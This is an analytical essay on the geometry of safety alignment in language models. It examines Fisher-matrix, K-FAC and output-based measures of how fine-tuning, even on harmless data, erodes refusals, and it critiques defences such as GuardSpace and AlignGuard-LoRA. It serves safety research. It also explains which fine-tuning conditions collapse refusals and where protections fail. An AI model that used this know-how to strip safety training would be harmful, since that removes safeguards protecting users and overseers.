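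This matters for safety because studies often use refusals as the dataset's answers to harmful prompts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* uses such an empirical estimate in its experiments. If the dataset's answer is always a refusal, the empirical squared length of the unit step for the earlier model that refuses with probability r is (1 − r)², while the true value is r(1 − r).

| Probability of refusal | True squared length | Empirical squared length |
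|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The empirical matrix thus gives the most weight to prompts the model already fails to refuse, and almost none to those it refuses most reliably. Sampling the answers from the model avoids this.

### Which symmetries the approximations preserve

For any large model, a method that needs the matrix itself has to approximate it. The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal entries, so each weight has its own scale and interactions between weights are left out. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes damped diagonal estimates as the ones used in practice. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a diagonal approximation converts correctly only under reparametrizations that change each coordinate separately.

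In the small network, the diagonal Fisher metric gives the right cosine for a and h both before and after rescaling, but it fails under rotations. At (1, 1), both rows of the Fisher block for w₁ and w₂ are (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) lies along the orbit, so its true length is zero, but the diagonal entries give it a squared length of 2. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the rows to (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the diagonal entries then give the same direction a length of zero. A rotation of the residual stream would therefore change a diagonal Fisher cosine, although it leaves Euclidean cosines unchanged.

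A less drastic approximation keeps one full block for each weight matrix and drops the interactions between matrices. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) writes a dropped block as E[g_l g_mᵀ], where g_l and g_m are the gradients for two different layers. The linear symmetries of a transformer act on each weight matrix separately, so each block converts correctly on its own. The approximation is therefore invariant under these symmetries, but it loses the null directions. Movement along an orbit changes two matrices in ways that cancel only when the interaction between them is included.

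Kronecker factorisation (K-FAC) compresses each block further. For a matrix W, let A be the average of aaᵀ over its input activations a, and let G be the average of gradient outer products δδᵀ, where δ here is the upstream gradient on the output side. K-FAC treats inputs and gradients as independent, which gives a weight change ΔW the squared length

tr(ΔWᵀ G ΔW A).

If a symmetry turns ΔW into LΔWR, then G becomes L⁻ᵀGL⁻¹ and A becomes R⁻¹AR⁻ᵀ, and the factors of L and R cancel in the K-FAC length. Because G and A are built from upstream gradients and activations, K-FAC gives more length to changes along directions that the model uses heavily. Ruscio and Thompson used the same activations and gradients to explain why unrelated updates share directions.

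| Inner product | Reordering units | Rescaling units | Value-output matrices | Residual rotation | Zero length along orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Preserved | Not preserved | Not preserved | Preserved | No |
| Full Fisher | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Yes |
| Full Fisher with damping | Preserved | Not preserved | Not preserved | Preserved | No |
| One block per matrix | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | No |
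| K-FAC, undamped | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | No |
| Diagonal | Preserved | Preserved | Not preserved | Not preserved | No |

The table assumes that the normalisation gains are folded in. Folding is a nonlinear reparametrization that mixes the gains with other weights, so if the gains are trainable, folding does not preserve the block and K-FAC versions.

K-FAC eigenvectors, like other Fisher eigenvectors, depend on the coordinates used for the weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) combines eigenvectors of the K-FAC factors G and A to split MLP matrices into components, and finds that language models are more likely to use the components with the smallest eigenvalues to recite memorised training text. This is evidence that the components are useful in the released coordinates, but rescaling hidden units could still reorder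 them in the MLP up and down matrices.

### Comparing safety with utility

Replacing the Euclidean denominator repairs the eigenvectors. Let F_s be the Fisher matrix on harmful prompts and F_u the Fisher matrix on ordinary ones. For each direction v, the ratio

vᵀF_s v / vᵀF_u v

compares how much v changes the answers to harmful requests with how much it changes everything else. The directions at which this ratio is stationary are the generalised eigenvectors, which satisfy

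F_s v = λF_u v,

and λ is the value of the ratio. When we rewrite the weights, both matrices convert in the same way, so

F_s′(Mv) = M⁻ᵀF_s v = λM⁻ᵀF_u v = λF_u′(Mv).

The eigenvalue λ is invariant, and the eigenvector transforms with the weights. Suppose the harmful prompts in the small network still have mean squares 1 and 4, and the ordinary prompts have mean squares 1 and 1. The direction that changes q then has λ = 4 and the direction that changes p has λ = 1, whether the weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) or (3, 1/3, 1, 1), so the ranking no longer depends on the rescaling.

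*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) uses this construction for the related problem of fine-tuning a model on a new task without losing its general abilities. It compares a matrix for the task with a matrix for pretraining, and each eigenvalue measures how useful a direction is per unit of forgetting risk. For safety, the generalised eigenvectors would address the objection from Ponkshe and colleagues more directly than leading singular vectors do, because a direction that every task uses heavily would have both a large numerator and a large denominator, and so would not rank highly.

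Along a symmetry orbit the ratio is 0/0, so those directions have to be removed first. A direction with zero length under F_u and positive length under F_s has an infinite ratio. Such a direction would be ideal for a defence, since it would change the answers to harmful requests and nothing else. But with a thousand ordinary prompts, at least 94% of the dimensions would have zero length under F_u, so infinite ratios would be easy to find and would mostly reflect the shortage of prompts.

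Damping F_u with the identity matrix would make the ratios finite but break the invariance. It is better to add a small multiple of a K-FAC matrix computed on a large, varied body of text. K-FAC transforms correctly under the linear symmetries, and it can have full rank with far less data than the exact matrix needs. The analyst should also test any direction found this way on ordinary prompts not used to find it.

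### Metrics on the quotient space

Another repair treats all weight settings on one orbit as a single point, which produces a quotient space. Da Silva and colleagues took this approach when they measured sharpness. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* constructs a metric for the quotient from a network's outputs on a fixed sample. At regular points, this metric gives zero length to the symmetry directions and no others, so it defines proper lengths and angles on the quotient. For squared-error training, it is equivalent to the Fisher metric.

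Removing the symmetry directions also corrects for the drift that Adam can cause. Suppose two training runs add a and h to the small network at (1, 1, 1, 1), and both also drift by (1, −1, 0, 0), the direction of the orbit there. The shared drift raises the Euclidean cosine between the updates from 0 to 4/6, or 0.67. Removing the part of each update that lies along an orbit leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), whose cosine is 0. The Fisher cosine is 0 without this step, because the drift has no Fisher length.

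A quotient metric doesn't have to come from the outputs. The two metrics that da Silva and colleagues used for attention depend only on the weights, so they require no prompts. Written for a head's value and output matrices, with Δ and Δ′ marking two weight changes, they are

tr[(W_V W_Vᵀ)⁻¹ ΔW_V Δ′W_Vᵀ] + tr[(W_Oᵀ W_O)⁻¹ ΔW_Oᵀ Δ′W_O]

and

tr[(W_Oᵀ W_O) ΔW_V Δ′W_Vᵀ] + tr[(W_V W_Vᵀ) ΔW_Oᵀ Δ′W_O].

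Under the value-output symmetry, the matrices T cancel in every term. The first metric measures each change relative to the current weights, and the second measures how much the change to each matrix alters the product W_O W_V.

Two invariant metrics can give different cosines for the same pair of directions. In the small network, the first metric divides each product of changes by the square of the weight that changes, and the second multiplies it by the square of that weight's partner. At weights (2, 1, 1, 1), the first metric gives a and h an inner product of 1/4 − 1 = −0.75 and a cosine of −0.6. The second gives an inner product of 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine is 0. No rescaling of the network changes either result. The results differ because raising w₁ from 2 to 3 is a smaller relative change than raising u₁ from 1 to 2, although the first step changes p by as much as the second changes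 q.

Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing between such metrics to choosing a preconditioner in optimisation. François and Ravera say that the metric used to separate symmetry directions from the rest is "not canonical". For safety, the Fisher metric has an advantage over metrics built from the weights alone, because an analyst can at least compute it on harmful requests.

A simpler option is to choose one standard weight setting on each orbit and measure Euclidean angles there. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Miyagawa, 2026) uses the balanced setting, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. In the small network, balancing (3, 1/3) gives (1, 1), so everyone who balances the network first gets the same angles.

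However, balancing is nonlinear and acts on each checkpoint separately. Balancing the start plus a gives weights of √2 everywhere, and balancing the start plus h gives (√2, √2, 0, 0). The differences from the starting point are about (0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41) and (0.41, 0.41, −1, −1), and their cosine is −0.38. The Fisher cosine at the start is 0 when the two inputs have equal mean squares. The two invariant procedures give different cosines because balancing shrinks an increase in p or q and magnifies a decrease. This effect would be negligible if the changes were small.

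## What have Fisher-based studies of safety found?

The Fisher length of a small weight change is the same in every equivalent weight setting, but the leading Fisher eigenvectors can differ between settings. Studies of safety use both, sometimes in the same formula. They argue that a few sensitive directions in weight space control refusal, and that even harmless fine-tuning moves the weights along them. The evidence that harmless fine-tuning can destroy refusals is strong, but the geometric explanations are less well supported.

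### Drift into sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality to safety directions is falsely reassuring. They first consider a random update of length η to a model with n weights. The expected harm to safety, measured as a KL divergence from the aligned model's answers, is about η² tr(F)/(2n), where tr(F) is the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues. When a few directions out of billions account for most of that sum, a random update will almost always be nearly orthogonal to them. But fine-tuning is not random, and it follows a curved path through weight space.

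Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights. After a time t, gradient flow has moved the weights by

−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, so (∇g)g describes how the path bends. Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. The Fisher matrix F for safety has d large eigenvalues and almost nothing beyond them. Their eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace, and P projects onto it.
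2. The fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to that subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The bend points into the subspace: ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

Under these conditions, the movement inside the subspace soon has a Fisher length of about γt²/2. The KL divergence is half the square of that length, so the safety loss grows like γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic scaling law and use it to explain why refusals can seem to survive the first steps of training and then collapse.

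A small network with outputs p = w₁w₂ and q = u₁u₂ shows how fine-tuning can change safety even when their gradients are initially orthogonal. Suppose safety depends on p + q, and fine-tuning increases p − q. At weights (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradients of p + q and p − q are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are orthogonal. Gradient flow from there gives p = e²ᵗ and q = e⁻²ᵗ, so p + q starts at 2 with zero slope and then grows by about 4t². If p + q is the mean of a normal distribution with variance one, the KL divergence between the initial and fine-tuned distributions is about 8t⁴. A straight path along the initial direction would change p + q by 2t², and the curvature of the actual path adds the other 2t².

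### Where the fourth-power law fails

The published proof does not establish the law. Its lower bound on the safety loss subtracts a remainder that grows with the cube of the distance travelled. That distance is proportional to t, so the bound has the form

loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³

for some constant C. For small t, t³ is much larger than t⁴. With γ = C = 1 and t = 0.1, the bound is 0.0000125 − 0.001, which is negative and therefore says nothing. The bound becomes positive only when t exceeds 8C/γ², but the expansion behind it is valid only for small t.

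A simple example satisfies all three conditions but loses no safety. The model has two weights (x, y), starting at (1, 0), and its safety output is its distance from the origin. The fine-tuning loss is the angle around the origin. At the start, the sensitive direction is the x-axis and the gradient points along the y-axis, so the two are orthogonal. The path follows the unit circle, so it bends towards the origin, along the sensitive direction. The theory predicts a safety loss of about t⁴/8, but the distance from the origin stays at 1. The effects of the path's bend and the output function's curvature cancel here, whereas in the small network they add up.

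An appendix excludes the circle by requiring the coupling γ to be stronger than the rate at which the sensitive subspace rotates. With that condition and an initial overlap of exactly zero, the law can be proved in a different way. The outputs have no first-order change, so they change in proportion to t², and the KL divergence, which is roughly quadratic in that change, grows roughly as t⁴. But if the initial overlap is small but nonzero, the loss at first grows as t².

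The law also depends on how the weights are written, because the second condition measures orthogonality with the Euclidean metric. In the network with weights (3, 1/3, 1, 1), which computes the same function, the same fine-tuning raises p at a rate of 9.11 and lowers q at a rate of 2. The safety output p + q therefore changes immediately, and the KL divergence grows like 25t². Training itself differs between equivalent weight settings, so this dependence is not only a flaw in the measurement. It does mean that the instability is a property of the model together with its coordinates and optimiser.

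The June 2026 listing of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) is probably a revision of the February paper. Its title is about adversarial attacks, but its abstract describes the Alignment Instability Condition, and the two papers share four authors. The June abstract is more cautious about the theory. The February version calls degradation inevitable under its conditions, while the June abstract describes "quartic onset" along gradient-flow paths and conditions under which fixed, first-order protection "can fail". It still states that the three properties are sufficient to guarantee degradation, which the circle example contradicts unless the revised conditions include the one about rotation.

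Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, estimate the alignment lost to an update δ with the full expression ½δᵀFδ rather than with eigenvectors. The updates they count as safe form an ellipsoid, which transforms with the weights because the expression is invariant. But the expression is accurate only for small updates, and the ellipsoid is unbounded in directions where F is zero. In the circle example, a straight step of length 1 along the y-axis has zero Fisher length, but it raises the distance from the origin to 1.41 and produces a KL divergence of 0.086.

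### An overlap score on seven datasets

Springer and colleagues tested the simpler prediction that fine-tuning does more damage when its weight difference has a larger Fisher length on safety data. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. They built an empirical Fisher matrix F from the compressed gradients, compressed the weight difference in the same way to a vector z, and defined the overlap score as zᵀFz.

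The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. The selected Alpaca examples are harmless instructions that earlier researchers chose because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2 3B, full | Llama-3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
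| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

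Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The score did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the ordinary datasets, although these examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Springer and colleagues' description of the ordinary datasets implies that the mathematics data had low overlap on Qwen. If so, the score did not reflect a rise in harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

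Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that the cause is intruder dimensions, the new singular vectors that LoRA adds, and they say this supports their "theoretical result on parametrization dependence". The February paper contains no such result. It also includes the claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics.

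The experiment doesn't test the drift theory, because the score is computed from the difference in weights after training, which doesn't show whether the model entered the sensitive subspace immediately or by a curved path. Measuring the overlap and the safety loss at many points during training would show which happened, and whether the loss grows with the fourth power of time. Because the score requires the trained weights, developers can't use it as a warning before training, although the paper proposes this use.

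Springer and colleagues also report that the Fisher eigenvalues drop sharply, as their first condition requires. Some of this drop is guaranteed, because 100 gradients give a matrix with at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. A comparison with 100 ordinary answers would show how much of the drop is specific to safety.

### Noise from the random projection

Random projection preserves dot products only approximately. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical error in a cosine is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, which is about 0.016. The overlap score averages squared dot products between the weight difference and the safety gradients, so the errors don't cancel. If c is the true cosine between a gradient and the weight difference, the projected version of c² is on average about

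c² + 1/4,096.

For unrelated vectors in a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, c is typically about 0.0003, and the noise term is about 2,300 times larger than c². The overlap score is then roughly tr(F)‖ΔW‖²/4,096, where F is the Fisher matrix before compression. Since tr(F) is the same for every dataset, the score would rank datasets by how far training on them moved the weights.

Whether this happened depends on the true cosines. Updates to the same model share activations, which can raise their cosines well above chance. At c = 0.05, the real signal would be about ten times the noise. But Springer and colleagues report neither the cosines nor a comparison with ‖ΔW‖² alone. Their result under full fine-tuning may therefore show only that harmful data moved the weights further.

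The exact dot product between a gradient and a weight difference is invariant, but the noise depends on the two vectors' Euclidean lengths, which can change with the coordinates. In the small network, the gradient of p and the weight difference a = (1, 0, 1, 0) have a dot product of 1 before and after the rescaling. The product of their squared lengths rises from 4 to 91, so the same projection would be much noisier in the rescaled network.

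This calculation doesn't need the projection. With 100 safe answers, the exact score for a matrix is the average of 100 squared dot products, which can be computed one at a time without building a Fisher matrix or storing many gradients.

### Is safety more concentrated than other skills?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues compared safety with another skill. They made two safer versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training one on 256 examples of refusals and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all three models on harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. ASAM is a training method that favours flat regions of the loss.

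| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, full with ASAM | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| 256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The damage also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, in a model aligned with DPO, and with a second instruction dataset. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did not prevent the damage, and more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

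Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. That fits Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 69.7%, but Llama's fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. With LoRA, Llama's score fell only to 68.2%, so LoRA may have protected refusals simply by changing the model less.

To explain the collapse, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. They used 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers, and 100 science questions from SciQ with the correct answers. Before any extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. They conclude that fewer directions control refusal than control scientific knowledge.

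Similar wording among the refusals could also produce this difference. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and refusals tend to resemble each other, whereas answers to science questions vary. If 100 gradients have equal lengths and the same cosine with one another, a top share of 0.491 requires a cosine of 0.37, and a share of 0.271 requires 0.18. Gradients for any stock sentence might be that similar. Computing the Fisher matrix for harmless prompts that all receive the same polite answer would separate the effect of wording from the effect of safety.

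### Why alignment flattens the empirical Fisher matrix

Extra safety training reduced the largest safety eigenvalue by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Guo and colleagues interpret this as alignment making the safety geometry flatter, but fitting the target well would by itself shrink the empirical Fisher matrix. In the earlier example of a model that refuses with probability r, raising r from 0.90 to 0.99 divides the empirical squared length by 100 but the true squared length by only about nine.

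They drew the 100 safety prompts from the same 10,000 examples on which they had trained the aligned model for five epochs, so the model likely fits those prompts closely. New harmful prompts, with answers sampled from the model, would better test whether the geometry itself became flatter.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety eigenvalue for the MLP down matrix in the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 in the science comparison. A worse fit to the refusals would also raise the eigenvalue, but it should do so in every layer, and the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell. A worse fit therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and something about the late layers did change.

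The size of that change still depends on coordinates. Suppose fine-tuning doubles w₂ in the small network, which doubles p. If the weights start at (1, 1), the Fisher eigenvalue for p rises from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5. If they start at the equivalent (3, 1/3), it rises from 9.11 to 9.44, a factor of 1.04. The down matrix can be rescaled in the same way.

| Statistic | Same in every equivalent weight setting? |
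|---|---|
| Fisher length of a small weight change | Yes |
| Exact rank of the Fisher matrix | Yes |
| Largest eigenvalue, and its change during training | No |
| Share of the sum held by the largest eigenvalue | No |
| Number of eigenvalues above a threshold | No |
| Rate of successful harmful requests | Yes |
| Effect of swapping activations between two checkpoints | Yes, if both checkpoints use the same coordinates |

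Guo and colleagues also computed Fisher matrices for the MLP gate, which no known symmetry can rescale once the normalisation gains are folded in. The same late-layer rise in the gate would therefore be better evidence than the rise in the down matrix. The problem of fit would still affect both, because both were computed with the same refusals as targets.

### Evidence from activations

Guo and colleagues also studied the models' activations, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on angles or eigenvalues in weight space. They defined a refusal margin as the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest score among a set of compliance tokens, at the first position of the answer. They computed this margin after each layer by applying the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream. The damaged model seems to have kept a refusal signal that no longer determined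 its answer. Its refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but its compliance scores rose earlier and further.

They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into another during a run. Copying the aligned model's residual state after the last layer into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the difference in margin. Copying in the other direction removed the aligned model's preference for refusing. Rotating the residual stream in the same way in both models would not change these results.

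The 96.9% is weak evidence that the last layer itself causes the failure. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer, so the copied state almost completely determines the token scores. Nearly any pair of models with similar unembeddings would give a figure close to 100%, wherever the damage began. A better test is how much more patching the last layer restores than patching the layer before it. The effect of patching increased with depth and was largest at the last layer, which fits both late damage and damage that accumulates gradually.

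Simple recovery tests support the idea that fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing it. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of successful harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 refusals and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256.

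Nguyen, Le, Tran and their co-authors reach a similar conclusion by studying loss landscapes. They report that a model's loss on harmful content keeps its shape after fine-tuning, whichever method is used, and that safety moves to less influential regions of the weights. Their repair method uses second-order information to restore safety. The finding that a model can recover its refusals doesn't depend on coordinates, although which regions count as "less influential" again may.

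### Defences that weight some directions more than others

*AlignGuard-LoRA* penalises the Fisher length of the part of an update along leading Fisher eigenvectors. Das, Borah and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of alignment than with ordinary fine-tuning. Rescaling the weights can change which eigenvectors lead, but it does not change the Fisher length of an update. In the paper's own example, the Fisher matrix has 9 and 1 on the diagonal, so the first axis is the sensitive one and the penalty on an update (Δ₁, Δ₂) is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². If a programmer stored the first weight at three times its value, the penalty on any given change to the model would stay the same, but both eigenvalues would be 1 and no axis would stand out as critical to alignment.

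A more basic problem is that Das and colleagues compute this Fisher matrix from the loss on the user's task, so its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the task is most sensitive. The formula includes no measure of safety. In support of their choice, they report that small movements along these directions reduced correct refusals on DriftCheck, their test of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the leading directions amplify whatever a model learns. The main comparison by Das and colleagues includes ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning, but no version with a Euclidean penalty of equal strength, so it does not isolate the benefit of the Fisher weighting.

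Zhang and colleagues report that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace, that gradients for useful tasks spread over many more dimensions, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Shared wording among refusals could also explain this, since one refusal would give nearly the same gradient as another. The ordinary dot product is better justified for gradients than for weight differences, because a small step of gradient descent on the task changes the safety loss in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Removing the component of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient therefore removes that step's harm to safety, to first order. This justification is weaker for Adam, which changes the direction of the step.

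*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* presents GuardSpace, which uses activations and not the Fisher matrix. The method collects a layer's input activations on harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X and computes C = XXᵀ. It then does two things:

- It finds the singular value decomposition of WC, freezes the leading components of the weight matrix W, and starts the LoRA adapter from the 128 smallest.
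- It restricts the adapter to changes ΔW that satisfy ΔW X = 0, so that the layer's output on those prompts stays the same.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports an average harmful score of 2.7% for its method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 10% harmful examples mixed into four tasks. The score was 8.1% for AsFT and 43.1% for ordinary LoRA. Average task performance was also slightly higher than with AsFT (64.4% vs. 62.8%).

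The restriction accounts for nearly all of the safety benefit. On GSM8K the harmful score was 3.6% with both the restriction and the special starting point, 5.2% with the restriction alone, and 52.0% with the special starting point alone. The condition ΔW X = 0 does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If a symmetry turns ΔW into LΔWR, the activations become R⁻¹X, and the product is LΔWX, which is still zero. The decomposition of WC is not invariant in this way, though using the square root of C instead of C would at least have made its singular values independent of stretches on the input side.

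The restriction also addresses part of Springer and colleagues' argument that a fixed projection protects only temporarily. If the first layer's output on a prompt does not change, the second layer receives the same input, and so on up to the token scores. This holds for updates of any size, so curvature in the training path cannot remove the protection. In the experiments, the rate of successful harmful requests stayed near its minimum for all eight epochs with the restriction, and rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it.

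The guarantee covers only the activations in X. New harmful prompts, or the words of the model's own answer, may produce others. This is why the number of prompts matters. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and about 4% with 220. An exact version may also prevent learning. With 520 prompts of a dozen tokens each, X would have over 6,000 columns for a layer with 4,096 inputs, enough to span every input direction. A working implementation probably has to treat small eigenvalues of C as zero. For the attention output and MLP down matrices, which eigenvalues count as small depends on the coordinates.

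The GuardSpace experiments compare the decomposition weighted by C with a Euclidean control, a plain decomposition of W. When up to 1,024 of the smallest components were deleted, harmful requests succeeded at most 5.2% of the time with the weighting, but far more often without it. The main ablation removes the restriction on the adapter but doesn't compare it with a different restriction. Restricting the adapter to a random subspace of the same size would test whether the harmful prompts matter or whether any comparable limit on training would work as well.

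## Can safety be compared through outputs instead of weights?

GuardSpace protects a model by keeping a layer's outputs on harmful prompts fixed, a condition that means the same thing in any coordinates. Outputs can also be used to compare two models. An analyst gives both models the same prompts and compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. Symmetries and reparametrizations don't affect the result, because they don't change those probabilities. The comparison therefore still works when the hidden units of only one checkpoint have been shuffled, which would ruin a comparison of weights.

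### Three ways to compare outputs

The simplest measure is the KL divergence between the checkpoints. Let π_A and π_B be their next-token probabilities after a prompt x and the first t − 1 tokens of an answer, written y_<t. The divergence at position t is

D_t = Σ_v π_A(v | x, y_<t) log [π_A(v | x, y_<t) / π_B(v | x, y_<t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The analyst then averages over prompts. The order of the models matters. If an aligned model refuses with probability 0.99 and a fine-tuned copy with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.64 with the aligned model first and 1.61 with the copy first. The number also has no direction, so it can't show whether harmful training reversed alignment or changed something else.

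Token scores before the softmax, called logits, do provide a direction. Writing z for the list of logits, the alignment update and the harmful update change it by

Δz_A = z_aligned − z_base and Δz_H = z_harmful − z_aligned.

The analyst can join these lists over all prompts and positions into two long vectors and compute their cosine. The analyst has to subtract each list's mean first, or the unembedding translation could change the cosine.

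Two weight changes can be orthogonal even when their effects on the output are opposite. Part of the small network computes p = w₁w₂. Suppose alignment moves these weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and harmful training then moves them to (2, ½). The weight changes are (1, 0) and (0, −½), which are orthogonal. But p rises from 1 to 2 and then falls back to 1, so the cosine between the output changes is −1. The tiny weight cosines that Yang and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with harmful training that fully reverses alignment's effect on the answers to harmful prompts.

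Output changes can also be compared across models with different pretraining, for which the cosine between weight changes isn't meaningful. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on eight tasks shifted the match between images and text prompts in six image–text models. The average cosine between shifts was 0.473 for different models fine-tuned on the same task and 0.227 for the same model fine-tuned on different tasks.

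The third version replaces the actual change in outputs with a linear estimate. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes it for a single layer, and for all the weights θ it is

f(θ + δ; x) ≈ f(θ; x) + J(x)δ.

Here f gives the logits, δ is the weight difference, and the Jacobian J(x) contains the rate at which each logit changes with each weight. Like the Fisher inner product, Jδ is invariant under linear symmetries, but it is invariant under a nonlinear reparametrization only for infinitesimal weight changes. The first two measures are exactly invariant in both cases, for weight changes of any size.

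The Jacobian also predicts how training on one prompt affects another. A gradient step on prompt x′ changes the weights by −ηJ(x′)ᵀg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits. The logits for prompt x then change by about

−ηK(x, x′)g, with K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ.

K is called the tangent kernel. Unlike Jδ, it depends on coordinates, as it should, since equivalent networks can train differently.

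Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used these ideas to work out which logit changes affect safety. At one position in an answer, let S be the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Let π⁺ be the next-token probabilities given that it will be safe, and π⁻ the probabilities given that it won't. A small logit change then alters S by about

S(1 − S)(π⁺ − π⁻)·Δz.

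The vector π⁺ − π⁻ is a safety direction in function space. Changes of style that are equally likely in safe and unsafe answers do not affect it. But it differs for every prompt and position, and Huang and colleagues call these quantities intractable to measure at the scale of a language model. Their experiments test only qualitative predictions.

### When the linear estimate fails

If both weights in p = w₁w₂ rise from 1 to 1.01, the linear estimate of the change in p is 0.02 and the true change is 0.0201. If both rise to 2, the estimate is 2 and the true change is 3. The estimate leaves out the product of the changes in the two layers.

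In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) split the exact change in a network's outputs into three parts: the linear estimate, a polynomial for interactions between layers, and a remainder caused by the nonlinear activation functions. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, the interactions between layers made up most of the nonlinear change throughout training.

Fine-tuning does not always stay in the range where the linear estimate works. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep it there by penalising the distance from the pretrained weights, and they prove a bound on the remaining error. The bound assumes a squared loss. It is also loose, because it stays positive and grows with training time even for a model that is exactly linear. A strong penalty can also prevent the model from learning its task.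 Huang and colleagues need a weaker condition, that the relative structure of the tangent kernel stays roughly stable. They say it is unclear whether this condition holds at industrial scale.

The probability of refusal can drop suddenly even when the logits change linearly. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.99 and fine-tuning steadily lowers the refusing token's logit by 5. Extrapolating from the initial slope gives a refusal probability of 0.94, but the softmax gives 0.40. The softmax's nonlinearity is a simpler explanation for delayed failure than the curved training path in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, and tracking the logits during training would help distinguish the two.

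### Where in an answer the models differ

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each position of an answer. They used a jailbroken model to generate a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests, then gave both models the same partial answers. For Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

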